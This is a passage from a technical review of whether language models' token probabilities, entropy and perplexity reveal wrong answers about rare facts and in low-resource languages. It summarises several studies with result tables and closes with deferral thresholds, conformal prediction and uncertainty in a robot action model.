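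The judge accepts a date if the model gives it a probability above 1/364, where 364 is the number of wrong dates. It accepts the right date for each person whose birthday the model has learned, and rejects every date for everyone else, including the right one. On a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, it therefore wrongly rejects a fifth of the true ones, so its overall error rate is 10%. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate is at least twice the judge's, minus a miscalibration term (zero here) and a correction of 2/364. The minimum is therefore 19.5%, and the actual rate is 19.9%, because one in 365 guesses about unlearned birthdays is right by luck.

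In practice, one has to estimate the 20% from the facts seen once, which adds a further correction for sampling error. The minimum is then 18.0% with 100 million training examples and 7.7% with one million. The errors in this example are about people the model never saw. The facts seen once are used only to estimate how many such people there are, and the model may remember those facts perfectly.

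The theorem limits a calibrated model's accuracy, but not how informative its score is. In the birthday example, the negative log-probability is 0 for birthdays the model has learned and 5.90 for those it has to guess, so the AUROC is above 0.999.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the share of facts seen only once in training affects false statements, using very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the share of false statements to stay below the share of facts seen once. They also deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which reduced false statements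 by up to 40%.

### Accuracy falls faster than confidence

The models that Ni and colleagues tested had all been trained to follow instructions, so the theorem's assumption of calibration may not hold for them. The researchers defined a model's confidence as the average probability of the $T$ tokens $g_1, \dots, g_T$ in its answer:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} P(g_i \mid g_{<i})$$

Averaging token probabilities can make a guess look confident. Suppose a name has three tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.2 and the other two a probability of 1 because they complete the name. The model had only a 20% chance of choosing that name, but the average is 0.73. Averaging the log-probabilities and exponentiating the result would give 0.58.

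The questions asked for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. The table shows the three models that the researchers fully analysed on all three sets.

| Model | Films: accuracy | Films: confidence | Songs: accuracy | Songs: confidence | Basketball: accuracy | Basketball: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.715 | 0.904 | 0.364 | 0.790 | 0.134 | 0.601 |
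| Qwen2 7B | 0.401 | 0.817 | 0.255 | 0.777 | 0.098 | 0.748 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.942 | 0.986 | 0.719 | 0.947 | 0.350 | 0.791 |

Confidence was lower on the harder sets, but it fell much less than accuracy. From films to basketball, Llama's accuracy fell by 58 percentage points and its confidence by 30. Qwen2's accuracy fell by 30 points and its confidence by 7.

These averages show worse calibration but don't test discrimination. To test it, the researchers chose a confidence cut-off for each model, predicted that every answer above it was right and every answer below it was wrong, and counted how often the prediction was correct. Averaged over six models, it was correct for 81.9% of answers about films, 80.7% about songs and 68.7% about basketball.

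On basketball questions, five of the six models were right so rarely that the researchers balanced the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A random score would succeed about 50% of the time, and these models' scores succeeded 63% to 70% of the time. The score was weaker on the rarest facts but still informative. Lucky guesses may explain some of the loss, because a model that keeps naming big cities will sometimes be right. The study reports only an average AUROC, 0.84 over all models and question sets.

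Popularity may not be the whole explanation, because the three sets cover different kinds of fact. The songs and basketball players had similar numbers of Wikipedia pages, but articles mentioned songs together with their performers far more often than players with their birthplaces. The study is also correlational, and the researchers couldn't see the models' training data.

High confidence in a wrong answer sometimes reflected a real association between that answer and the subject of the question. For ChatGPT's wrong answers about songs, confidence correlated at 0.66 with the number of articles that mentioned both the song and the wrong performer, after controlling for how popular each was. The correlation was 0.50 for films, where a model might name the producer instead of the director, but only 0.04 for basketball. The other models showed weaker correlations for films and songs.

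### Confident errors after post-training

After pretraining, developers usually post-train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five models before and after post-training on 22,267 questions from PopQA and from TriviaQA, a set written by trivia enthusiasts. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts.

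| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Share of confident answers that were wrong, before | Share of confident answers that were wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. Confident right answers also became 1.7 to 3.6 times as common, so the reliability of a confident answer fell less than it would have from the increase in errors alone, but it still fell a lot. A user who trusted every answer above 0.95 would have been wrong about 3% or 4% of the time before post-training and 11% to 26% of the time after it.

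In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with public checkpoints, confident errors rose from 63 to 258 after fine-tuning on example answers, then to 621 after training on human preferences, and then to 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The average entropy of the first token fell from 3.63 to 1.94.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors after post-training to changes in the models' weights, not to the chat format that post-trained models use, but their figures only partly support this. Removing the chat format from Llama 3 8B cut its confident errors from 637 to 108, compared with 18 before post-training, so the format accounted for about 85% of the increase in that model. It accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in Qwen3 8B and about half in Mistral 7B.

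Some of the paper's results also conflict. Mistral's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% after post-training in the main comparison, but rises on both question sets in a separate breakdown. The exact counts are therefore doubtful, although confident errors multiply in every version of the results. In the breakdown, they grow by a larger factor on PopQA, which has more obscure subjects, than on TriviaQA. For Mistral, they rise from 42 to 1,180 on PopQA and from 21 to 450 on TriviaQA.

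Post-training could raise every confidence value without changing the order of the answers, so more errors above a fixed cut-off don't prove that the score has become worse at ranking them. The study doesn't compare AUROCs for all answers before and after post-training, but it does report them for confident answers from two post-trained models, with 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen, so even among answers that all looked nearly certain, small differences in entropy partly separated right answers from wrong ones.

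The researchers also checked how highly a model ranked the true answer when the model was confidently wrong. For 500 such errors from each of two models, they ranked every token in the vocabulary by its probability at the start of the answer and found the rank of the true answer's first token.

| | Mistral 7B, PopQA | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Qwen3 8B, PopQA | Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
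| Median rank of the true answer | 42 | 6 | 16 | 5 |
| In the top five | 21% | 46% | 28% | 56% |
| Outside the top 100 | 35% | 8% | 19% | 6% |

On common facts, the true answer was often close behind the model's top choice, which suggests that the model had learned something about the fact. On rare facts, the true answer usually ranked far lower. A rank of 42 is still high in a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, but that may only mean that the token could plausibly start a name. If a model is uncertain about a rare fact, its uncertainty may be spread over several wrong names.

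### Scores that rise on unfamiliar names and events

Other studies have found that token-level scores do respond to rarity. These studies use perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 50 means the tokens had a typical probability of 1 in 50.

*TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) gave models short lists of facts from Wikidata and asked for a sentence that expressed them in English, Spanish or Italian. It classed a subject as rare if Wikidata had few statements about it and it had a Wikipedia page in only one of the three languages. In English, Llama 3.1 8B had an average perplexity of 93 on rare subjects and 59 on common ones, and Qwen2.5 7B had 134 and 98. Both models also had higher perplexity on rare subjects in Spanish and Italian. Gemma 3 12B had lower perplexity on rare subjects in all three languages, with averages in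 English of 330 on rare subjects and 397 on common ones.

These perplexity values are surprisingly high for sentences that a model has just written from facts in its prompt. The researchers may have measured perplexity without the prompt, in which case it shows how unexpected each sentence is on its own. An unusual name would then raise it even in an accurate sentence. The prompt also supplied the facts, so the experiment didn't test whether the models could remember rare ones.

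Chen and colleagues measured the perplexity of their Classical Chinese model, which had to rely on what it had learned. They used 92 prompts about real historical events, 92 about invented events, and 92 that added an invented act to a real event, such as a poet passing an examination and then presenting "the art of flying". The average perplexity was 31 for real events, 75 for invented events and 133 for real events with an invented act. The groups' values overlapped considerably. If they were normally distributed, an invented event would have a higher perplexity than a real one about 77% of the time.

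The model's perplexity differed between real and invented events, but its writing did not reflect this difference. It used phrases such as "not known" or "never heard of" in 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of its answers to familiar ones. In the old texts it was trained on, officials often said "this foolish minister does not know" out of politeness before giving a detailed answer. The gap between the two rates is only suggestive, because it comes from seven checkpoints of a single training run. But over those checkpoints, perplexity became better at separating real from invented events, while expressions of doubt on unfamiliar questions did not become more common.

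The researchers repeated the perplexity test on seven other models in English and Japanese. All four English models and the largest Japanese one had higher perplexity on invented events, but the two smallest Japanese models showed no significant difference.

A model can be less confident about rare facts as a group even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within that group. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about common facts and 20 of 100 about rare facts, and its confidence is 0.9 for every common fact and 0.4 for every rare one. Over all 200 questions the AUROC is 0.85, because most of the right answers are about common facts and most of the wrong ones are about rare facts. Among the rare facts alone it is 0.5, because every answer has the same confidence. A system could use this confidence to send every question about a rare fact to a person,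 but not to identify the 20 that the model answered correctly.

Neither perplexity study graded answers to questions about rare facts, so neither tested whether uncertainty stays informative for them. The basketball questions come closer to testing this, and the score was somewhat informative within that set of mostly rare facts.

### How often frontier models guess

A model can also decline to answer when it lacks knowledge, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns nothing. Developers who train models to score well on these tests therefore also train them to guess.

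The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis uses its AA-Omniscience test to measure how often models guess. The test's hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

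These rates measure behaviour, not token probabilities. A model that guesses often may still assign its guesses lower probabilities than the answers it has learned, in which case a token-level score could identify many of the guesses. A low rate also doesn't show that a model can distinguish facts it has learned from facts it hasn't, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

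## Languages with little training text

A model can usually understand an English question about a rare fact it never learned, but in a language with little training text it may also misread the question. Token probabilities in such languages are often much less informative about whether an answer is correct, though usually still better than chance. It is harder to tell how much of this loss comes from the probabilities themselves, because lower accuracy tends to reduce the AUROC even when they detect guesses equally well.

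### Sixteen African languages

Grimbly tested ten open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in English and 16 African languages, including Swahili, Yoruba, Amharic and Ewe. The main benchmark, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-option exam questions per language, which professionals translated from MMLU. In another, AfriXNLI, models judge whether one sentence follows from a second, contradicts it or does neither. Uhura ARC-Easy, Belebele and Global-MMLU served as checks on science questions, reading comprehension and further languages. Grimbly also ran three models tuned for African languages but left them out of the analysis because they did no better than guessing even in English.

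The study compared three measures of confidence. Token probability is the model's probability for the option letter it chose, rescaled so the probabilities of all the option letters add up to 1. Stated confidence is a percentage the model writes after its answer. Self-consistency is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one. The models received each question once for every rotation of its options, so any preference for a particular letter would average out.

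Most of the results come from seven models with at least 7 billion parameters:

| | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| AfriMMLU, accuracy | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| AfriMMLU, AUROC of token probability | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| AfriMMLU, AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| AfriXNLI, accuracy | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| AfriXNLI, AUROC of token probability | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Token probability was a weak but informative score on AfriMMLU, ranking answers better than chance for almost every model and language.

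Guessing alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model either has learned the answer or picks an option at random, and that its score perfectly separates learned answers from guesses. Accuracies of 0.69 and 0.35 would then give AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.70. Both observed values are about 0.10 lower, so the difference between them is almost the same. Real models have also learned some wrong answers, so this calculation doesn't prove that guessing is the cause.

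Grimbly discarded right English answers at random until English accuracy fell to the level of the African languages, and the AUROC gap stayed the same. This doesn't rule out lucky guesses as a cause of the gap. Random discarding removes known answers and lucky guesses in the same proportion, so it doesn't reproduce the larger share of lucky guesses that the African languages probably have among their right answers. The control shows only that having fewer right answers to compare doesn't lower the AUROC by itself.

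### Two ways to adjust for difficulty

A fairer comparison needs a measure of how hard each question is. Grimbly measured difficulty by the share of up to 5,226 models on a public leaderboard that got the English question wrong, and separately by the error rate of the other models in the study.

The accuracy-matched comparison adds English questions, hardest first, until English accuracy on them reaches the African-language level. It then compares the English AUROC on that subset with the African-language AUROC on all questions. A variant keeps every English question but gives the hard ones more weight until the accuracies match.

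The equal-difficulty comparison sorts the English questions into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. Within each group, it computes one AUROC for the English answers and another for the answers to the African-language versions, and then averages over the groups. This removes most of the AUROC gained by separating easy questions from hard ones. The simulation by Xia and colleagues showed that this gain can be large.

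The two approaches give very different answers. The table shows the African AUROC minus the English one for token probability on AfriMMLU:

| Comparison | Difficulty from leaderboard models | Difficulty from other models in the study |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 | −0.216 |
| Accuracy matched, hardest English questions only | +0.015 | +0.024 |
| Accuracy matched, hard questions weighted more | −0.001 | −0.048 |
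| Equal difficulty, groups weighted equally | −0.191 | −0.157 |
| Equal difficulty, groups weighted by English right–wrong pairs | −0.158 | −0.116 |
| Equal difficulty, groups weighted by African right–wrong pairs | −0.196 | −0.168 |

Matching accuracy nearly removes the gap, while comparing at equal English difficulty keeps between 54% and 91% of it.

The gap shrinks under accuracy matching because confidence in English also predicts correctness poorly on hard questions. On the tenth of English questions ranked hardest by the leaderboard measure, the AUROC was 0.54, lower than the average for African languages over all questions. Models gave confident wrong answers to many of these questions. Accuracy matching therefore compares ordinary Yoruba exam questions with the English questions most likely to mislead a model, which could hide a real weakness in the Yoruba confidence scores.

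The equal-difficulty comparison has the opposite problem, because a question that is easy in English may be hard in Yoruba. In the four easiest groups, accuracy in African languages was 46 to 56 percentage points below accuracy in English, but in the hardest group it was only one point below. Accuracy on the same questions in English and in African languages had a correlation of just 0.35, so difficulty in English is a poor guide to difficulty in African languages. The gap that remains in this comparison could therefore still come from questions being harder for the model in those languages.

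Some evidence supports that explanation. Across models and groups, the AUROC difference closely followed the accuracy difference (a correlation of 0.86), and the fitted AUROC difference was near zero where the accuracies were equal. But the two accuracies were close only when both were near chance, and no score could have ranked the answers well in those cases. To settle the matter, researchers would need questions that models answer well above chance and about equally well in both languages.

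Belebele comes closer to this, since some models answered at least half of its questions correctly in some African languages. There, the accuracy-matched comparison favoured the African languages by 0.11. This comparison has the same weakness, because it again relied on the English questions that confidence ranks worst. On AfriXNLI, matching accuracy also reversed the gap, while matching difficulty left most or all of it.

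### How many questions a model can safely answer

To measure how useful the score is for deferral, Grimbly let each model answer only its most confident African-language questions, as many as it could without exceeding its error rate on the full set of English questions. On average, the seven models could answer 7.6% of the AfriMMLU questions (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%). If the score had ranked all their correct answers above their wrong ones, they could have answered 50.8%.

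Gemma 2 9B answered 69% of the English questions correctly, so its permitted error rate is 31%. It answered 38% of the African-language questions correctly. With a perfect ranking of 100 African-language questions, the 38 right answers would come first, and the model could add about 17 wrong ones before its error rate reached 31%. The upper limit is therefore about 55 answers. With its actual ranking, the model could answer only 13.

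Coverage was below 10% for most African languages and only about 20% for Swahili, the highest. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Grimbly chose each cut-off after seeing which answers were right. The error limit was also lenient, since the models' English error rates ran from 18% to 45%. Low accuracy and poor ranking each account for about half of the shortfall from full coverage.

An AUROC of 0.60 alone would not show how low the coverage is, because AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while coverage at a strict limit depends on the few answers with the highest confidence. If many of those are wrong, the model has to defer nearly everything, even if the score ranks the other answers slightly better than chance.

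### Larger models and translated questions

Larger models widened the gap between English and the African languages, although their scores improved in both:

| Model | English accuracy | African accuracy | English AUROC | African AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

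The gap grew because increasing model size raised accuracy much more in English than in the African languages. Across all the models and languages, AUROC rose with accuracy along roughly the same curve. The 32B models were compressed, so the table may understate the effect of size.

Machine-translating the African-language questions into English helped a little. For the eight models below 32B, it raised accuracy by 9 percentage points and AUROC by 0.06. At equal English difficulty, it narrowed the gap from 0.18 to 0.14. Reading the question in an African language therefore seems to explain part of the problem. The elementary mathematics results are consistent with this, since most of the answer options are numbers and the raw gap was about half as large. Grimbly used a small translation model with 600 million parameters, and its mistakes may account for some of the remaining gap.

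The models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than token probability did. On the AfriMMLU questions where both prompts produced a usable reply, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 in the African languages, compared with 0.60 for token probability. In English, the figures were 0.68 and 0.83. Stated confidence also had a higher ECE in the African languages (0.56 against 0.43), while both signals had an ECE of 0.23 in English. The comparison is imperfect because the two prompts led to the same answer on only 73% of the African-language questions.

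Self-consistency didn't solve the problem either when Grimbly tried it with 10 and 40 samples on three models. None of the models could answer any questions in African languages at its English error rate, and the extra samples raised the AUROC by at most 0.024.

### Resource level across more than 100 languages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 MMLU questions in each of 15 languages and Belebele's reading questions in 122 language varieties. Each prompt included eight worked examples in the language of the question. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave the option it chose.

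All eight models had a higher AUROC in English than their average across other languages. Llama 3.1 8B had 0.80 in English and averaged 0.64 in the others, while Qwen3 8B had 0.82 and 0.73. On Belebele, Llama's AUROC rose with the number of web pages in a language (rank correlation 0.66). None of these comparisons adjusts for accuracy, which also tends to be higher in languages with more text.

The researchers also grouped the 15 languages by resource level. Their low-resource group consists of Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba, most of which have far more text online than the languages in Grimbly's study. The group averages can mislead because some models almost never answered correctly in certain languages. Mistral answered only one of 1,000 Bengali questions correctly, while random guessing would have got about 250 right. Its Bengali answers were probably not option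 letters, and its AUROC of 0.65 compares that single right answer with 999 wrong ones.

The last two columns of the table are recalculated from the figures for each language and leave out every language in which the model's accuracy was below 20%.

| Model | Low-resource AUROC | High-resource AUROC | Low-resource, accuracy of 20% or more | High-resource, accuracy of 20% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
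| Phi-4 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Phi-4's score was close to chance in the low-resource group, while the other models' scores were somewhat informative. DeepSeek's high-resource average is low mainly because of Korean, where the model answered 11 of 1,000 questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.22. Without such cases, every model has a gap of at least 0.05 between the high- and low-resource groups. Mistral's gap is the least certain because only Indonesian and Swahili remain in its low-resource group.

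Grimbly's study also covers Llama 3.1 8B, but with different questions and prompts. The model's AUROC was 0.79 in English and averaged 0.60 over the African languages. Zhou and colleagues found 0.80 in English, 0.61 in Swahili and 0.58 in Yoruba. This close agreement makes it less likely that either result depends on the details of the prompt.

Llama's average confidence in Yoruba was almost the same on right answers (31.5%) as on wrong ones (28.7%), compared with 68.0% and 44.2% in English. Its accuracy in Yoruba was about 27%, close to its average confidence, so the ECE was only 0.08, the lowest in any language except English. In French the ECE was 0.14, but the AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.58 in Yoruba. Someone who looked only at calibration would trust the model's confidence more in Yoruba, although it is much better at finding errors in French.

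By contrast, Aya Expanse 8B, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident. Its confidence averaged 77% over all the languages, while its accuracy was below 50%. In Yoruba, its ECE was 0.30, nearly four times Llama's, but it separated right answers from wrong ones about as badly as Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.61.

Training on more languages may improve calibration without closing the gap in ranking between English and other languages. Qwen2.5's training text covered 29 languages and Qwen3's covered 119. Between the two versions, the difference in ECE between English and other languages fell from 0.055 to 0.016, but the difference in AUROC rose from 0.08 to 0.09 because AUROC improved slightly more in English. The models also differ in other ways, including the total amount of training text, so this evidence is only suggestive.

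The calibration gap also appears outside multiple-choice questions. When Llama wrote its own answers to factual questions, confidence based on the average token log-probability had an ECE of 0.14 in English and 0.34 in other languages. For step-by-step mathematics, the figures were 0.19 and 0.43. Zhou and colleagues don't report AUROCs for these tasks, so it is unclear whether confidence was also worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones in other languages.

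### More confidence without more knowledge

Instruction tuning can make a model overconfident in languages with little training text. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on instructions in languages with plenty of text, then tested them on MMLU questions in 42 languages. In Yoruba, which the fine-tuning data did not include, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

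Their figures for Amharic and English show how much the effect depends on the model. The table compares two base models with versions fine-tuned on OpenHermes, a set of synthetic instructions. Entropy is in bits, with a maximum of 2 for four options.

| Model and language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Entropy before | Entropy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Amharic | 0.268 | 0.281 | 1.89 | 1.47 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
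| Gemma 2 2B, English | 0.461 | 0.529 | 1.55 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Amharic | 0.292 | 0.297 | 1.78 | 1.68 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 0.603 | 0.627 | 1.26 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Before fine-tuning, Gemma was barely better than guessing in Amharic, so it was reasonable that it divided its probability almost evenly among the four options. Fine-tuning made it noticeably more confident, but it was still barely better than guessing. Its confidence rose even more in English, while Llama's hardly changed in Amharic. Overconfidence after fine-tuning is therefore not limited to languages with little text, but Gemma's accuracy improved by almost seven points in English and only about one in Amharic.

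Huang, Lu and colleagues report calibration but not AUROC. A fall in entropy from near its maximum lets the scores vary more, but their results don't show whether the added variation follows correctness or is noise.

### Smaller losses where accuracy is high

The score stays much more informative when the model is good at the task. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 "decision models" in 14 languages. These are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option on a list, such as the tools an assistant could use. They are newer than the models in the other studies and mostly larger, with 26 to 57 billion parameters. They answered 87% to 91% of the English questions correctly.

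The researchers compared each language with English on translations of the same questions. They also calculated the share of questions a model could answer while keeping its accuracy at 95%, with a threshold chosen separately for each language. The table shows four of the languages:

| Language | Change in accuracy from English, in points | AUROC, English versions | AUROC, translated versions | Coverage at 95% accuracy, English | Coverage at 95% accuracy, translated |
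|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −1.8 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 86% | 78% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 87% | 71% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 85% | 62% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 86% | 60% |

The AUROC fell slightly less in Swahili than in Spanish, although Spanish has far more text. Only Tamil had a clearly larger drop, and its AUROC of 0.85 was still higher than the 0.82 that Grimbly's models reached in English. So the score can still be informative in a language with relatively little text. Coverage fell much further than the AUROC did, mainly because the models made more mistakes and had to defer more cases to keep accuracy at 95%.

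These results don't contradict Grimbly's, because the models, the tasks and most of the languages differ. Many of the decision tasks, such as identifying the topic of a text, also need less specialised knowledge than an exam. A language model translated about a fifth of the non-English questions, which probably made them easier. On Tamil reading questions, the 25 models averaged 84% accuracy with human translations and 93% with a language model's translations of the same questions. Tests that use machine translation may therefore underestimate the loss for users.

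Whether data for a language are sparse also depends on the model. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points of accuracy on average, while the 13 built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. The gap existed before the developers fine-tuned them, when Qwen3.8 lost 21.4 points and Gemma 4 lost 3.9. Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8 themselves on 24,000 examples. Replacing 2,000 of the English examples with Tamil ones cut the loss from 19.6 points to 13.9, and replacing 8,000 cut it to 11.9. The Tamil examples therefore made up for only part of what pretraining had left out. Du and colleagues didn't test whether they also improved the ranking.

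Confidence scores can also be less useful outside English because they are too low on correct answers. Yao (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages to three commercial classifiers and accepted an answer only if its confidence cleared 0.9. When a classifier answered a request correctly in both English and another language, the English version was still more likely to clear the threshold, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. Accepted answers were rarely wrong, so speakers of other languages mostly faced more deferrals rather than more errors.

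Unlike the AUROC gap on AfriMMLU, this coverage gap remained after Yao reweighted the languages to equal accuracy. If a classifier multiplied every confidence in Tamil by 0.95, fewer Tamil answers would clear the 0.9 threshold, but their ranking, and therefore AUROC, would stay the same. A separate threshold for each language would correct for that, but English still had higher coverage when Yao fitted such thresholds to a common 5% error rate. Uniformly lower confidence therefore can't be the whole explanation. Translating the requests into English nearly closed the gap at the 0.9 threshold, but English still had higher coverage at the 5% error rate.

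## Using the score to decide when a model should ask for help

A deferral system computes an uncertainty score $u$ for each case and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. It keeps the model's answer if $u \le \lambda$ and sends the case to a person or a stronger system if $u > \lambda$. This rule can fail on rare cases because the score may rank them badly and the threshold is usually set using common cases.

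### What deferral can achieve on 1,000 rare cases

Suppose a model would answer 400 of 1,000 rare cases wrongly, and people have time to take over 300. If the score is uninformative, using it is like choosing the 300 at random, so they include about 120 of the cases the model would get wrong. The model then gets about 280 of the remaining 700 wrong, an error rate of 40%, the same as with no deferral. With a perfect score, people would take over 300 cases the model would get wrong, leaving 100 errors among the 700, or 14%.

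Real scores fall in between. The two middle rows of the table assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| AUROC | Wrong answers among the 300 deferred | Wrong answers among the other 700 | Error rate among the 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 120 | 280 | 40% |
| 0.60 | 150 | 250 | 36% |
| 0.80 | 217 | 183 | 26% |
| 1.00 | 300 | 100 | 14% |

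At an AUROC of 0.60, people catch 30 more errors than they would with a random selection, for the same amount of work.

Deferring cases to people at random also reduces the total number of errors. If a model gets 400 of 1,000 cases wrong and people correctly answer 300 chosen at random, the expected total falls to 280. A deferral system can therefore reduce errors even when its score is uninformative, so a fair test compares it with random deferral at the same rate.

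### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold so that the system misses no more than a chosen share of the model's errors. In a simple version, an engineer collects $n$ cases that the model got wrong, sorts them by uncertainty score, and chooses the largest acceptable miss rate $\beta$. The threshold goes just below the $k$-th lowest score, where

$$k = \lfloor \beta\,(n+1) \rfloor$$

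With 99 wrong answers and a miss rate of 20%, $k$ is 20. If there are no ties, the score of a new wrong answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions before, between and after the 99 old scores. The system fails to defer the new answer only if its score falls below the 20th lowest old score, which happens with a probability of 20%.

This argument requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, which means that swapping them would not change any probabilities. Random draws from the same source are exchangeable, but a rare case usually isn't exchangeable with a calibration set of common cases. If wrong answers about obscure people tend to have lower uncertainty than wrong answers about famous people, the system will miss more than 20% of the wrong answers about obscure people. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning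 LLMs* (2026) calibrated on some languages and evaluated on others, and notes that the guarantee does not hold under this change.

Calibrating on rare cases alone would restore exchangeability, but it requires enough labelled errors from those cases. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 20% takes at least four, and guaranteeing at most 5% takes at least 19. With fewer, $k$ is zero and the guarantee holds only if the model defers every case.

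The guarantee also puts no limit on how many right answers the system defers. A random score can meet the 20% limit by deferring 80% of both right and wrong answers.

### A threshold from common cases applied to rare ones

Suppose an engineer sets an entropy threshold of 0.7 using common cases, but the score is saturated on the rare ones, with every entropy below 0.05. The model never asks for help, and all 400 wrong answers reach users. If the score is flat and high, with every entropy near 1.3, the model always asks for help, so people handle all 1,000 cases and the model saves them no work. A flat score can also be low, like the entropy of 0.325 in the earlier support-ticket example, and then the model never asks for help.

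An engineer can spot these failures without labeled answers, because the deferral rate on the rare cases falls to zero or rises to 100%. This check would not detect a score that is unrelated to whether the model's answers are correct.

Moving the threshold solves the problem only if the score still tends to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model picks it out of 24. GPT-4.1's token probability for its chosen piece averaged 0.97, although it picked the right one only 53% of the time. An average that high means a threshold of 0.9 would have let through at least 73% of its choices. But the AUROC was 0.64, so a much stricter threshold would have caught somewhat more wrong choices than right ones.

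The right threshold also differs between ordinary datasets. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* set thresholds for 19 uncertainty scores to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured how far the share caught on trivia questions was from the target. For Llama 3 8B's average token log-probability, the gap averaged 3 percentage points when the threshold came from other questions in the same trivia set, 9 points when it came from a different set of factual questions, and 10 points when it came from school mathematics. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap for the same score was 4 to 6 points wherever the threshold came from. None of these datasets was chosen for its rare cases, so the test doesn't show how large the gap would be on rare cases.

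### Token uncertainty in a robot

Training examples are scarce in robotics. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Some output the movements as tokens, so they can use the same uncertainty scores as a language model. Earlier work, such as *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), applied conformal prediction to planners that choose among a few high-level actions. Movements are harder to monitor because an error can build up gradually over a long sequence of tokens.

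In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) tested whether the token probabilities of the model π0-FAST reveal when a robot arm needs help. They fine-tuned the model on 80,419 action steps in a toy kitchen and recorded 160 attempts at four familiar tasks, such as putting corn in a pot. An expert marked a step as needing help whenever the model's action did not contribute to the task.

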